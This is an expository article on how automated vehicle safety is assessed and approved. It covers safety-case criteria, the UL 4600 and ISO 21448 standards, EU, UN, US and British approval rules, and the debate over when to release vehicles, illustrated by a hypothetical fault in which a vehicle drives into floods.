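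A positive risk balance can hide a serious fault. In an earlier example, a vehicle had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and would still have had 81% fewer if it drove into every flood it met. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) therefore distinguishes global criteria, which apply to the vehicle's overall record, from scenario-based criteria, which apply to the risk in particular scenarios. The flood fault would barely change the vehicle's result on a global criterion, but the vehicle would fail a reasonable criterion for floods. For unknown scenarios, the developer has to show with sufficient confidence that the remaining risk won't violate any of the criteria.

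Waymo has published the method behind its safety case, though not the full case. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023) groups hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour or the operation of the service. Some of the company's acceptance criteria apply to individual events and others to totals, such as the predicted number of collisions. Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) describes twelve criteria for approving a new software release.

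One of Waymo's tests compares the software with a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. In simulated reconstructions of 16 fatal crashes in which the Waymo had to respond to another driver's mistake, the model avoided 10 and Waymo's software avoided 12. A difference of two crashes is too small to show that the software is better. Still, an attentive driver is a more demanding standard than an average driver. The comparison covers only reconstructed conflicts, but it can reveal a weakness in one type of conflict that a good overall record would hide.

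### What the standards require

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), includes long lists of topics for developers to consider. The publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, gives examples such as what happens if mud covers a sensor, and expects the safety case for a large fleet to answer thousands of such questions.

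The lists make developers less likely to forget something, but they are not complete. UL Standards & Engagement expects design teams to add items for their own ODD. For example, a developer whose city has many underpasses might add standing water. The organization calls the standard's requirements necessary but possibly not sufficient.

UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, according to UL. A developer that follows it has covered the required topics in a well-organised argument, but its vehicle may be more or less safe than another company's. Koopman, who helped develop the standard, writes in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that experts within the development team judge the technical substance, while a separate assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The developer doesn't have to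 publish the technical content, so outsiders may be unable to find out how many test floods support a claim that a vehicle can detect flooding.

Under ISO 21448, developers improve the system or restrict its use, then judge whether the residual risk is low enough for release. For unknown scenarios, they need a statistical target, like the one for unintended braking.

Nolte and colleagues analyze an invented case in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The vehicle is driving too fast to stop because it cannot predict the movements of people it can't see. The underlying problem is that the specification never mentioned hidden areas where pedestrians might be. The developers can add these areas to the vehicle's model of the world, label them in the training data, and require the vehicle to respond to them. This analysis works for hazards that someone has thought of, and developers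 could use a similar one to add water depth to a specification after a flood.

Both standards also apply after release. According to GlobalSpec, UL 4600 covers field data collection, software updates, and changes in the surroundings, such as new kinds of object on the road. Nolte and colleagues argue that evidence against a development decision must lead to a new evaluation and, if necessary, an update. In severe cases, the company should ground the fleet until it has solved the problem.

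Monitoring corrects mistakes faster in a larger fleet. Suppose the vehicle actually recognises only 60% of the floods that forecasts miss. A fleet driving 17 million miles a month, as Waymo's did in spring 2026, would drive into deep water about twice every three months instead of once every ten months, as the safety case predicts, so the developer would soon have reason to revise the safety case. A pilot fleet driving 100,000 miles a month would have one such incident in 20 years.

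Counting near misses can give an earlier warning. The European Commission presented research in October 2026 that tested such indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes of human drivers, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and time to collision scored 0.832. Neither would warn of a flood on an empty road, so the developer would need a separate indicator, such as the number of times other road users report water that the vehicle did not detect.

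### Four approaches to approval

Governments differ in who judges the evidence and how much of it a company must provide before release.

| Rules | Who judges the vehicle before release | Evidence about situations that the rules don't list | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A national approval authority | Scenarios that the manufacturer generates by a documented method | In-service reports to the authority |
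| UN Regulation No. 185 | The approval authority of a participating country | A safety case and an audited safety management system | Reports of critical and significant occurrences |
| United States | The manufacturer | No specific federal requirement | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| Britain (draft) | The Secretary of State for Transport | Behaviour consistent with ten safety principles | Annual assessment, investigations and sanctions |

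The EU's rules are most precise about familiar situations. They require an ADS travelling at up to 60 km/h in towns or on rural roads to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the ADS must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. For situations the rules don't list, the manufacturer must generate scenarios to cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations" in the ODD. A flood is clearly foreseeable in a rainy city, but a manufacturer and an authority could disagree about whether water rising around a queue of traffic is foreseeable.

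Under the European Commission's rules, the approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, assesses its safety concept, examines how credible its simulations are and tests the vehicle in the most relevant scenarios. The manufacturer must also describe the uncertainty in its results. Approval means the authority accepts the residual risk for entry into service, but the manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

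The EU's original 2022 rules cover vehicles in predefined areas, vehicles on fixed routes between hubs, and automated parking. The EU has since amended them, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), the EU rules tie the comparison with human drivers to the system's operational design domain (ODD), whereas an older UN regulation for automated lane keeping does not. The difference matters because a vehicle confined to quiet streets should have fewer crashes than the average driver even if it drives no better.

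The UN forum's vote in June 2026 produced two texts with different legal effects. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals under a 1958 agreement. A notice dated 30 July gives these countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation is not yet in force, but it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, and each country must incorporate it into its own rules.

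Both texts require evidence from simulation, tracks and real roads. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as the "center of gravity" of the technical regulation and reports that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or extra tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the vehicle must record safety-relevant data, which investigators could use to reconstruct what happened in an unexpected situation.

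The UN regulation requires an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but manufacturers decide much of what that means. Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they should explain how they determine and apply this standard, and no approach is considered better than the others. Two companies could therefore gain approval using quite different comparisons with human drivers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain pointed out in September 2026 that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment provisions.

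In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and no federal standard tests how well an ADS drives in unfamiliar situations. NHTSA can demand a recall if it finds a safety defect, and states may require their own permits, as California does. This approach lets companies release and improve vehicles quickly, but the first public evidence of a fault may be an incident, as it was with the school buses.

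According to DLA Piper's *US DOT issues groundbreaking proposals for regulation of automated driving systems* (2020), NHTSA proposed using standards such as ISO 21448 and UL 4600 to address rare situations that ordinary tests don't cover. In July 2026 it began to update its 2017 voluntary guidance, with planned chapters on safety cases and roadworks. The public can comment until July 2027. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA also asked for comments on the UN text. A country that cannot incorporate the text only has to notify the UN forum and explain why.

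Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles. Their aim is for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" (section 2, *Statement of safety principles*, 2024). The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), published for consultation in June, proposes ten principles, including keeping control during unexpected events, adapting to road and weather conditions, and driving autonomously only within the vehicle's design limits. The department had yet to consult on the details of the authorisation process.

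The department decided against a numerical target, partly because British trials will be too small to show statistically whether a vehicle meets one. It proposes to assess driving behaviour instead, and expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers. A short driving test supports this inference fairly well for a human learner, because someone who handles ordinary traffic usually understands that a car can't drive through a river. The inference is weaker for software that can pass a hard test and fail an easier one, so assessors would need evidence that good behaviour in the tests extends to situations outside them.

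### When to release

Approval rules determine who decides, but researchers disagree about how much evidence should come before the decision. Sifakis and Harel argue that autonomous systems are too complex for traditional engineering models, and that end-to-end machine learning cannot make them trustworthy enough either. In their view, nobody can currently give guarantees for these systems as strong as those for other critical systems, and new theoretical foundations are needed. The autopilots that failed in simple traffic give some support to their caution.

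Kalra and Groves, in the RAND report *The Enemy of Good* (2017), argue that waiting for nearly perfect vehicles would lead to more deaths. They modelled hundreds of possible futures for American roads and compared releasing vehicles that are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Over the long term, waiting never saved a significant number of lives, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Early release saved more lives because people adopted the vehicles sooner and experience on the road helped developers improve them.

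Their model assumes that the vehicles are 10% safer than human drivers at release. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing even a 20% improvement in deaths takes about 5 billion miles, so a developer could not know before release that its vehicles were 10% safer. Suppose human drivers would have 12 deaths over a billion miles. A vehicle that is 10% safer saves 1.2 lives over that distance, while one that is twice as dangerous causes 12 more deaths. If these are the only two possibilities, release saves lives on average only if the chance that the vehicle is safer exceeds 91%.

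Releasing vehicles gradually is the best answer to this objection. If the company discovered after 100 million miles that the vehicle was dangerous, and stopped, the loss would be 1.2 lives instead of 12, and the required chance would fall to 50%. Deaths alone wouldn't reveal the problem that soon, but injuries might. Waiting can also lead to more crashes. By June 2026, Waymo's vehicles had had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If regulators had insisted on guarantees first and people had driven those miles instead, most of the avoided crashes would probably have happened.

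Someone who shares Sifakis's doubts can answer that Waymo's success was not guaranteed when it began, isn't evidence about another company's software, and doesn't rule out a serious fault in Waymo's own next release. Defenders of early release can reply that any new version could have a serious fault, so a rule requiring a guarantee each time would also delay repairs.

Koopman (2024) objects to judging safety by average risk alone, and defines a system as acceptable if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints. These can limit the risk to particular groups as well as the total risk. Suppose human-driven cars kill 80 occupants and 20 pedestrians, and automated ones kill 50 occupants and 30 pedestrians over the same distance. Total deaths fall by 20%, but deaths rise by half among pedestrians, who never chose to use the vehicles.

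Britain's draft principles address this problem by requiring vehicles to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. So far, Waymo's vehicles have not shifted risk in this way. The Department for Transport cites the company's figures for 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, in which injury crashes were 92% less common for pedestrians and 82% less common for cyclists. Other fleets could have a different pattern, and even if pedestrians as a whole are safer, some groups, such as wheelchair users, might not be.

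Koopman also expects surprises to continue after release, so the company's response to them matters as much as its record. A response such as stopping the fleet can also cause harm. Waymo's vehicles have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If the whole fleet stopped for a month and people drove the 17 million miles it would have driven, there would be about 53 more injury crashes, compared with about one a month from the flood fault in the earlier example.

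Kalra and Groves's reasoning would therefore favour leaving the fleet on the road. By Koopman's definition, vehicles known to drive into floods would still be unacceptable if avoiding floods is one of the safety constraints. The company can avoid most of this conflict by restricting trips only in places and weather where floods are likely, provided it understands the fault well enough to identify those trips.
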